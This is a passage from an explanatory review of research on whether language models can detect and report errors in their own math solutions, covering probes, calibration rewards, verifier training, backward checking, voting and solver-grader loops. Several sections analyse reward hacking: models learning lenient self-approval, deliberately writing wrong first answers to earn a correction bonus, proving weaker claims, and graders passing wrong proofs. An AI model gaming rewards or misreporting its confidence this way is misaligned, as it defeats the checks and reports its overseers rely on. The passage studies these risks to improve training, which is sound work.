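The companion abstract, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, explains that a reviewer then found a flaw. The corruption had changed the working but left the final answer visible. In Jane's problem, this would be like changing the sum to 5 + 8 = 16, leaving the conclusion at 13 apples, and then measuring the probability the model gives to 13. A model can copy the 13 whether or not it has detected the mistake in the sum.

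Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this effect can be strong. Corrupting the last third of the steps in GSM8K solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. Without that line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

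#### Surprise without a verdict

The AIME study team ran four new tests on eleven models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families. In one, they changed the visible answer as well. In another, they measured how unexpected each token was, which is usually calculated as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. In the third, they asked for an explicit yes or no, and in the fourth, they varied the prompt's format.

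Two of the tests separated right from wrong solutions for every model and every problem. The surprise measure, for example, showed a signal at the exact place where the researchers had corrupted the solution. The researchers call this ability "perception" and the ability to express it as a yes or no "verbalization". Every Qwen and R1-Distill model passed the yes-or-no test, but the Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 base models gave nearly the same verdicts for right and wrong solutions. At 7 billion parameters, training a model to follow instructions made the difference between its verdicts on right and wrong solutions more than five times as large.

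A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it should assign a low probability to a number that doesn't fit the preceding text. This is a weak form of error detection, because a correct but unusual step can also get a low probability. A checker that sees only one solution has no original to compare it with, and must decide whether an unlikely token is wrong or just unexpected.

The best evidence that the model could detect errors but not report them comes from fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 1,000 examples that taught it only to answer yes or no. After five minutes of training, the difference between its verdicts on right and wrong solutions rose from zero to 2.67 on the study's scale. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics. It probably taught the model to express a distinction it could already make, though it might also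 have taught it to recognize how the researchers corrupted the solutions.

A clear difference between verdicts also doesn't guarantee a low false approval rate. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 99% for right solutions and 90% for wrong ones would distinguish them, but it would approve them all if it always chose the more likely word. The original test also still fails, so a training method that needs the model's correct solutions to these problems has none to use.

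### The model's own mistakes

Researchers inserted the errors in all of these experiments, and Tsui's tests showed that inserted errors can be much easier to catch than a model's real mistakes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes find errors that models' confidence doesn't reveal, but it also uses artificial errors. Its 900 corrupted solutions come from rules such as adding 1 to a result or using the wrong operator.

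Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied mistakes a model actually made in three-digit addition. Their probes could read both the sum the model was about to give and the correct sum, even when the two differed. Error detectors trained on the model's activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model was right. Probes trained on these sums also worked on GSM8K problems that need only addition, and asking the model to redo the steps the probes flagged improved its accuracy.

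For harder problems, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect errors in models' own solutions to MATH problems. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The probe distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe estimated a more than 50% chance of an error.

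Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them. However, the probe may mostly be detecting hard problems. AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong solutions, usually to different problems, and the wrong solution is usually to the harder problem. Given only the first step of each solution, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.79, although many of the errors can't have happened by then.

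Choosing among several solutions to the same problem removes this advantage, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. The table shows each method's accuracy when choosing from twelve solutions.

| Model | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The probe was little or no better than chance, though its scores did contain some information about individual solutions. On 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B gave both right and wrong answers, the average error score was 0.48 for the wrong answers and 0.28 for the right ones. A signal of difficulty would still help the model state its confidence, because it could report lower confidence on problems it will probably fail, but the signal is much less useful for checking a particular solution.

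The researchers also tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers, by changing activations and by asking for a second attempt, but neither method helped much. Accuracy rose by just 1 point even when they asked the model to revise only its wrong answers, which is a limit on correcting answers rather than on checking them.

Reasoning models also leave some of this information unused. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether the answers a model reaches partway through its reasoning are correct. The models often kept working after they had reached the right answer, and stopping them once the probe classified an answer as correct cut the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy.

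A probe that works well on one benchmark may fail on another. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) warns that probes can learn surface cues such as the length of an answer. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

### When the information is missing

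The reasoning models in the third section, which approved flawed solutions with right answers, seem to be a different case only for some flaws. For GPT-oss-20B, Sun and colleagues found that even a probe trained partly on wrongly approved solutions did little better than chance on them overall, as if the sign of the error had disappeared. The results for each flaw suggest this for missing premises but not for shuffled steps.

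Other models seem to detect missing premises when they solve the problem themselves. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven open models 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable. When the prompt hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the second probe's prediction changed much more often than the first's. For Gemma 4 31B, only the second prediction changed on 34.6% of the unsolvable problems, and only the first changed on 6.6%.

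Xiros and colleagues infer that the hint changes what a model says more than what it has detected. However, the way the probes were trained makes some of this difference inevitable. A problem is equally solvable under every prompt, so a probe that predicts solvability learns to ignore the prompt, while the other probe has to respond to it. The models' behaviour is better evidence. With the hint, they rejected many more of the unsolvable problems but few of the solvable ones, so they must have had some information about which problems were solvable.

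The result may differ from Sun and colleagues' because of the solutions being graded. Their flawed solutions used the missing fact as if the question had stated it, so a model reading them has a number to work with, while a model solving the problem from scratch has to notice that it needs one.

It is therefore most plausible that a model has detected an error without reporting it when it can work out the correct step itself, as with Jane's apples, or when it detects an oddity, such as shuffled steps, but doesn't treat it as a fault. When the model has misunderstood the problem, it more likely lacks the information needed to detect the error. As far as its answers show, the DeepSeek model that wrongly excluded some arrangements of the numbers around a circle had no correct count to compare with its 28, and teaching it to say "no" more readily would not supply one.

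## Does training cause overconfidence, and can it correct it?

The usual reward for training reasoning models on math depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage a model to state its confidence accurately. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. An attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as a sound solution, and a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model expressed certainty or doubt. Saying "I don't know" also scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training favors guessing.

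This reward doesn't directly favour high confidence, though. A model that wrote "20% sure" after every answer would earn as much as one that wrote "100% sure". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the pressure towards high confidence comes through token probabilities, because any model that maximizes the reward must put all its probability on a single correct solution. But the reward only allows a model to become nearly certain of one solution and doesn't require it, since a model that writes each of two correct solutions half the time also earns the full reward.

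### What training does to confidence

Several studies measured stated confidence before and after training with a final-answer reward, as a baseline for their own methods. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) did the same with that model and Qwen3-8B. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) used two models from Cohere. The table gives results on math problems. AUROC again measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than random.

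| Study and model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% → 72.9% | 39 → 26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% → 56.9% | 54 → 40 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 55.6% → 66.6% | 42 → 32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | 46.4% → 57.4% | 44 → 37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 76.1% → 78.9% | 21 → 21 | 0.64 → 0.50 |
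| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 75.1% → 83.3% | 14 → 16 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

Calibration error fell for the Qwen models because their accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already very high, not because their confidence fell. For Damani and colleagues' model, the highest possible average confidence (accuracy plus calibration error) rose from 95% to 99%. Finlay and colleagues' 7B model had a Brier score of 0.210 after training, almost equal to its error rate of 21.1%, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer.

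In five of the six rows, AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the models' confidence was of little or no use for identifying wrong answers. The exception is Lee and Lee's result for Qwen3-8B, although the other study of that model found that AUROC fell.

The damage is clearer outside math. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on math raised the accuracy of Finlay and colleagues' 7B model by only 3 points, to 38.6%, but its average confidence rose from at most 78% to about 99%. In Lee and Lee's tests of Qwen3-8B on six sets of questions from other subjects, the model's calibration error rose from 34 to 48 points and its accuracy fell by 4 points.

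In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the average token probability Qwen3-8B gave its own solutions on the 2024 AIME also rose during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five sets of math problems, overconfidence measured from these probabilities grew from 31 to 36 points, but ordinary calibration error fell from 31 to 25. The overconfidence figure leaves out groups of answers in which the model was too cautious.

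The evidence on instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, is older and more mixed. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that standard reinforcement learning worsens calibration. They also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained on human preferences had better calibrated stated confidence than token probabilities. Training may therefore harm the calibration of what a model tells its user less than it harms the calibration of its token probabilities.

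Some results suggest that learning to reason improves calibration. The reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' lifespan test were much better calibrated than the chat models. Damani and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models improved their calibration by reflecting at length, though one also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident. These findings are consistent with the table, because a model that writes out its doubts has more to base its confidence on, but a final-answer reward doesn't teach it to use those doubts when judging its confidence.

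All the models in the table have 30 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not apply to the newest commercial models, some of which now readily report that they have failed to find a proof.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. After answering, the model analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

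*z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score for that one answer. At 60% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one scores −0.6² = −0.36. At 100% confidence, the scores are 1 and −1.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p*, so the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model states its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

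Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model earned nothing for correctness, it could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the full reward, that strategy earns 0, less than an honest attempt would earn.

The logarithmic score would not work here, although it also favours honest probabilities, because its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07. That is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

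The reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. After training on 15,000 math problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 72.7% accurate on three math benchmarks, compared with 72.9% under the final-answer reward. Its calibration error was 10 points instead of 26, and its AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.47. On other subjects, its calibration error was 25 points instead of 49, though its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

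The model still missed some signs of error in its own solutions. Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the solver's answers were right. On math, its calibration error was the same 10 points, but it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. On other subjects, the solver trained to state its own confidence did slightly better.

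A further test measured the effects of the reward and the written analysis of uncertainty separately, using HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. When asked to analyse its uncertainty, a model trained on final answers cut its calibration error only from 37 points to 34. The new reward reduced the error to 9 points without the analysis and to 3 points with it.

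### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Later studies found that this reward can make models worse at solving problems. The table compares it with the final-answer reward and each study's proposed method. Each cell gives accuracy on math problems, then calibration error in points.

| Study and model | Final-answer reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% / 37 | 56.5% / 14 | 60.8% / 13 |
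| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 40 | 54.8% / 22 | 56.5% / 18 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 32 | 66.0% / 16 | 66.1% / 15 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% / 35 | 52.1% / 29 | 56.7% / 25 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 78.9% / 21 | 78.6% / 9 | 78.0% / 3 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 83.3% / 16 | 82.6% / 3 | 81.7% / 2 |

Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy in every row, but usually by 2 points or less. The largest loss on a single math test in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* was on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, or by about two of the test's 30 problems. The same model did better with this reward than with the final-answer reward on three of the other four tests. Finlay and colleagues' 30B model had a more worrying loss outside math, getting 42.8% of the GPQA science questions right instead of 59.9%.

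#### A proof of conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a proof that, in an overconfident model, a training step that improves either accuracy or calibration worsens the other. The proof assumes that right solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Making right solutions more common then raises average confidence, whereas improving calibration requires lowering it.

Higher accuracy also improves calibration, which the proof leaves out. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to its right solutions and 85% to its wrong ones, and 40% of its solutions are right. Its average confidence is 89%, so it is overconfident by 49 percentage points. If training raises the share of right solutions to 50%, average confidence rises to 90%, but the overconfidence falls to 40 points. The conflict in the proof appears only if accuracy stays fixed while the model adjusts its confidence.

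Damani and colleagues' formula suggests a simpler explanation for the lost accuracy. At confidence *q*, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. On a hard problem where the model is rightly only 10% confident, a right answer therefore scores just 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a reward for correctness alone. Lowering confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 10% gains 0.24, which is more than the model would gain by finding the solution. This could explain why the losses in that study were on AIME, its hardest material, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

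#### Separating the two goals

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* addresses the problem by applying the final-answer reward to the text of the solution and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The target for the confidence combines whether this attempt was right with the share of eight attempts at the same problem that were right. That share is a steadier guide to the model's chances than one result. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 41.6% on the 2024 AIME. Its average accuracy over the five tests was 4.3 points higher than with Damani and colleagues' reward, but its calibration error was only about 1 point lower.

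The calibration reward in this method doesn't quite favour honest confidence, because it penalizes the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. Suppose that 60% of attempts at a problem are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell whether its attempt is right, it gets the smallest average penalty by always stating 80% confidence. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating 60%, the actual share of right attempts.

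Finlay and colleagues replace a single confidence score, which mixes up two questions, with two separate scores. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it states how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this with the actual result. For the 7B model, calibration error on math fell to 3 points, and AUROC reached 0.81.

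Whether the improvement came from matching each confidence to its own target is less clear. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the 7B model's calibration error on math was slightly lower, at 2.4 points instead of 2.8. But matching helped the 30B model on math and both models on other subjects. The math results may also be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the test problems to choose which training stage to report for each method.

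Reading its own solution changed the 7B model's confidence only a little. On subjects other than math, its confidence rose by an average of 5 points after right answers and fell by 4 after wrong ones. Its stated confidence was therefore mostly an estimate of the question's difficulty, much like the signal that Yuan and colleagues' probes seem to have detected.

Lee and Lee have the model give separate confidence ratings for its reasoning and its answer. They penalize a gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and penalize confidence in both the reasoning and the answer when it is wrong. They aim to prevent high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning behind it is low. In all three models, their method recovered some of the accuracy lost under Damani and colleagues' reward and further reduced calibration error.

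Part of the improvement may come from a general push towards caution. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, the answer confidence that maximises the expected reward is *p* / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's chance of being right. If *p* is 60%, that is 0.6/1.24, or 48%. Rewarding understatement will improve the calibration of an overconfident model, but it would make a well-calibrated one too cautious. The reward also does not check the reasoning. If bad reasoning leads to the right answer, the model gets the highest reward by being fully confident in both the reasoning and the answer.

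### Teaching a model to check solutions

A model can also learn to approve or reject solutions instead of stating a probability. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, called a verifier, to do this for GSM8K. A solver model wrote many solutions to each training problem, the researchers used the answer key to label them right or wrong, and the verifier learned to predict the label. For each new problem, the verifier then picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct from many candidates. More recent methods train one model to both solve problems and check solutions.

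*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve a problem, check its answer and try again if it rejects the answer. The model first learns this routine from 3,000 to 5,000 examples, which include its own failed attempts. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems then improves it.

One study compared two ways of checking answers on 500 problems from MATH. In one, the model solves the problem again and compares answers. In the other, it tries to confirm the answer without re-solving the problem, for example by substituting the answer into the original equation. The study's figures imply these error rates for the check of the first answer.

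| Model | False approvals, solving again | False approvals, confirming | False rejections, solving again | False rejections, confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 22% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen2-7B | 33% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 32% | 9% | 17% |

Confirming the answer caught more errors than solving again but also rejected more right answers. For a solver with 80% accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's error rates would give a precision of about 89% by solving again and 91% by confirming. Over all the model's attempts, only 62% of its confirming checks gave the correct verdict, a lower rate than for either right or wrong first answers, so its checks after the first attempt must have averaged below 62%.

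Reinforcement learning then raised both the share of errors that the model caught and its precision, even when the reward depended only on the last answer. The apparent conflict with the earlier evidence about final-answer rewards arises because a verdict in S2R affects the model's score. If the model approves a wrong answer, it stops and scores badly, but if it rejects the answer, it gets another chance.

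#### Solving and checking in one pass

In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) have the model write its solution and a verdict on that solution in a single response. This takes 51% to 71% of the training time of an earlier method that used separate responses. On MATH, a 7B Qwen model trained only on final answers solved 74.5% of the problems and gave correct verdicts on 75.9%, only slightly more than the 74.5% it would have scored by approving every answer. After FABSVer training, it solved 77.4% and gave correct verdicts on 88.3%.

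The AIME results are harder to interpret. The model trained only on final answers solved 12.1% of the problems, and 21.7% of its verdicts were correct. If all its verdicts were readable, it must have approved at least 75% of its wrong answers. After FABSVer training, it solved 13.8% and gave correct verdicts on 85.8%, so it approved at most 16.5% of its wrong answers. But rejecting every answer would have made 86.2% of its verdicts correct, so it may have learned mainly that its answers to problems this hard are usually wrong.

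#### Learning only to check

Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions, rewarding them only for correct verdicts and not for solving problems. In each round, the model attempts a set of problems, and the researchers use the answer key to label each attempt right or wrong. They drop problems on which every attempt failed, then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for the model to judge.

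The table shows how often the trained models correctly judged solutions by a 7B DeepSeek model.

| Model | Before training | Trained only to solve | Trained only to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model became almost as good a checker by learning to solve as by learning to check. The models were tested on another model's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from their own.

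The checks became slightly useful in practice. Adding the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own solutions to a majority vote raised its accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same step lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained only to solve problems.

#### The effect on solving

Learning to check often made models a little better at solving problems, and didn't make them noticeably worse. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain. Its model writes an answer, a critique and, if the critique finds a fault, a revision. Training first rewards the answer and the critique's verdict, then the revision. The table gives average accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters. The studies used different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable.

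| Method | Trained only to solve | With training in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, S2R examples without reinforcement learning | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| Pan and colleagues, one response | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Han and colleagues, answer, critique and revision | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, alternating solving and checking | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, checking only | 38.9% | 38.4% |

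Training in checking doesn't account for all of these gains. Pan and colleagues also changed a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Without that change, their method scored 42.6%, less than 1 point above ordinary training. In Han and colleagues' method, rewarding answers and verdicts alone brought accuracy to only 43.9%, and the gain over ordinary training came after the model had also learned to revise.

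The last row is the most surprising, because training never rewarded that model for solving a problem. It also used about a quarter as many tokens as the model trained only to solve. Judging a solution often requires working through the problem, so rewarding correct verdicts probably strengthens some of the skills used in solving.

### Can a model learn to be lenient with itself?

If a model were rewarded for approving its own work, it would get the most reward by approving everything. The methods above avoid this by checking each verdict against an answer key. But a model can still gain reward by being lenient when most of its answers are right.

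Pan and colleagues saw this early in training, when their models approved nearly all their own answers. As the models got better at solving problems, more of these approvals were correct, so the reward for verdicts rose even though the models weren't learning to check. They began to reject wrong answers only when their solving improved more slowly. Chen and colleagues prevent this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that a model that approves everything is correct only half the time.

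The size of each reward matters too. Pan and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer that the model approves, 0.5 for a right answer that it rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rejects, and 0 for a wrong answer that it approves. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, approving it earns *p* on average. Rejecting it earns

0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.25*p*.

The model earns a higher reward for approving an answer whenever *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is above one-third. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, it earns 0.40 if it approves and 0.35 if it doesn't, even though the answer is probably wrong. This reward therefore favours leniency on uncertain answers, although the model is strict on AIME.

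A poorly chosen reward can also encourage a model to make its task easier. In the last stage of Han and colleagues' training, the model gets extra reward for correcting a wrong first answer, but no extra reward for being right the first time. A model that could solve the problem on its first try could therefore get more reward by writing a wrong answer and then "correcting" it. This would not show up in the accuracy of its final answers.

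Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model scores best by making the claim it is most sure of. This does no harm when a question has one correct answer, because an easier claim won't match the answer key. But a model asked to prove a theorem could instead prove a weaker statement with high confidence, so the grader must also check that the proof is of the original theorem.

#### Human grades

The methods above rely on an answer key, so their false approval rates don't count approvals of bad reasoning as errors. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for writing proofs, learned from human judgments instead. According to Pan and colleagues, its developers used human-annotated data to train a verifier and a "meta-verifier", which checks the verifier's work. They then used feedback from these on proofs and on assessments of proofs to train a model, through reinforcement learning, to write proofs and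 judge its own.

The second checker addresses the problem that a verifier can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, as GPT-4o-mini often did in the AIME test described earlier. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a verifier that invents a fault in a wrong solution gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault.

Human graders would have to mark proofs that weren't used in this kind of training to show whether it makes a model lenient. The closest evidence comes from Dekoninck and colleagues, who trained a small judge on human labels from the Open Proof Corpus and found that it matched the labels on new proofs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Human labels can therefore teach a model to check new proofs. But that judge assessed other models' proofs and wasn't rewarded for approving them, so the result doesn't rule out leniency in a model that learns from its own grades.

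## Which checks work without retraining the model?

A user who can't retrain a model can still change how it checks an answer. They can present the model's answer as their own or add the word "Wait", but these methods change only the prompt and help little if the model has misunderstood the problem. Other checks add new information, such as fresh attempts at the problem, a program's output or a formal proof. Checks that depend less on the original answer can generally catch more kinds of error.

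### Working backwards from the answer

In backward checking, the model assumes that its answer is right and tries to recover a number removed from the question. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model write several candidate answers to a word problem. For each candidate, the model combined the question and the answer into a statement, the researchers replaced one of the original numbers with X, and the model solved for X. They did this for each number in turn, repeated the process several times, and kept the candidate that most often led back to the original numbers.

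One check that needs no retraining is to hide a number in the question and use the model's answer to recover it. In one example, Dana earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earned over the weekend. She worked 13 hours on Saturday and Sunday, so she earned $169. The check treats Saturday's 10 hours as unknown. Earnings of $169 at $13 an hour mean 13 hours, and subtracting Sunday's 3 leaves 10, which matches the number in the question. If the model had forgotten Sunday and answered $130, the same steps would give 10 − 3 = 7, and the mismatch would expose the mistake.

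If the model counts Friday as part of the weekend, it gets 22 hours and $286. If it makes the same assumption when working backwards, it finds that 286 / 13 = 22 and 22 − 9 − 3 = 10, which matches the hidden number, so the wrong answer passes. It also passes when any of the other three numbers is hidden, whereas the right answer, $169, fails every time. The check tests whether the answer fits the model's reading of the question, not whether that reading is correct.

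Numbers that don't affect the answer cause another problem. Friday's 9 hours have nothing to do with the $169, so a model that reads the question correctly can't recover them. *Get an A in Math* (2023) compares two rules on answers known to be right. It recommends hiding one number chosen at random over requiring the model to recover every number, and points out that this also takes fewer calls to the model. Requiring every number would always reject Dana's $169, while the random choice would accept it three times out of four. But because the comparison uses only right answers, it can't show how many wrong answers each rule would accept.

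Some questions don't work in reverse because more than one number fits the answer. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, but if the 17 is hidden, 7 and 12 fit equally well. *ReverseMath* (2026), which reverses problems to create new ones, uses a model to screen each reversed problem for multiple answers and for wording that gives away the hidden number.

Weng and colleagues tested backward checking on two models. It raised the GSM8K score of the stronger one, an early OpenAI system, from 60.8% to 65.1%, but the weaker one only went from 13.8% to 13.9%. Both models are long out of date, but the results are still useful for comparing methods because the researchers tried others on the same models. A majority vote raised the stronger model's score to 78.0%, and adding backward checking to the vote gained only another 0.3 points.

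### Majority voting

In a majority vote, the model makes each attempt without seeing the others, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the rest.

Whether voting helps depends on how often the model is right and how much its wrong answers agree. Take a problem where every attempt gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three attempts is right with probability

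*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

That is 65% for *p* = 0.6 but only 35% for *p* = 0.4. More attempts widen the difference.

| Attempts | Vote is right if *p* = 0.6 | Vote is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 41 | about 90% | about 10% |

The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer gets four times as many votes as any other.

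*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a popular wrong answer. The problem asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. In 40 attempts, a model answered 23 in 24 of them and 21 in the other 16. The numbers are 21, 23 and 25, so most attempts gave the middle number instead of the smallest.

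Backward checking corrected this vote. The researchers hid the 69 and had the model calculate the sum ten times from each answer. It got 69 every time from 21, and 23 + 25 + 27 = 75 every time from 23. The model had mistaken the middle number for the smallest when solving the problem, but it didn't repeat the mistake when checking. If it had, it would have calculated 3 × 23 = 69 and approved the wrong answer.

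Jiang and colleagues score each candidate by taking the square root of its share of the votes times its share of the successful backward checks. The right answer gets √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63, and the wrong one gets almost zero. Even an answer with 39 of 40 votes would lose to its only rival if it failed every backward check and the rival passed one.

On about 60% of the problems where voting failed, at least one attempt had reached the right answer, so a better check could have found it. The combined method beat voting on six sets of problems, but it needs more model calls. Jiang and colleagues ran eight backward attempts for each combination of hidden number and candidate answer, so Dana's problem, with four numbers and two candidates, would take 64 calls on top of the 10 or 40 for the vote.

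Combining answers from several models doesn't always correct a common mistake. One research problem in MathArena's collection involves networks of one-way links in which no point has more than four links. The task is to find what share of the points must be removed, in the worst case, to eliminate every loop. The correct answer is 3/7, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that 89.6% of attempts, by several models, gave 2/5. If nine of those attempts were drawn at random and put to a vote, 3/7 would win about one time in a thousand.

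The models reached 2/5 by considering a network of five points in which every pair is linked, but missed a seven-point network that needs more removals. To justify the answer, more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's responses cited a 1988 proof that doesn't exist, while Grok and DeepSeek models usually wrote invalid proofs. The models agreed because they missed the same example, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of the answer.

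### Solver-and-grader loops

Two valid proofs of a theorem can look completely different, so voting doesn't work for proofs. Developers instead have one copy of a model write a proof and a fresh copy criticise it. The first copy then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof has passed review several times in a row.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these loops fail. In a "cognitive plateau", the grader keeps finding flaws that the solver can't fix. In a "cognitive well", the revisions lead to a wrong proof that the grader accepts. For example, on 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, a 2025 loop by Huang and Yang produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Experts gave the loop's proofs only 24% of the marks.

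The failure rate varies between runs. When Dang and colleagues ran the same loop, it accepted proofs for only 15 problems, and the benchmark's automatic grader gave 14 of them full marks. In the remaining proof, the solver had written that it had not found a full solution but had proved two partial results. The loop's grader still accepted this text in 6 of 20 new trials, apparently because it checked the partial results and not the original problem. When the researchers deleted the statement that the solution was incomplete, the loop's grader rejected the proof all 20 times.

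Requiring five passes in a row is weaker protection than it sounds, because the loop keeps searching until something passes. A proof with a 30% chance of passing one check has about a 0.2% chance of passing five independent checks (0.3⁵). Across 1,000 such proofs, the chance that at least one passes all five is about 91%.

#### Why the grader can't measure progress

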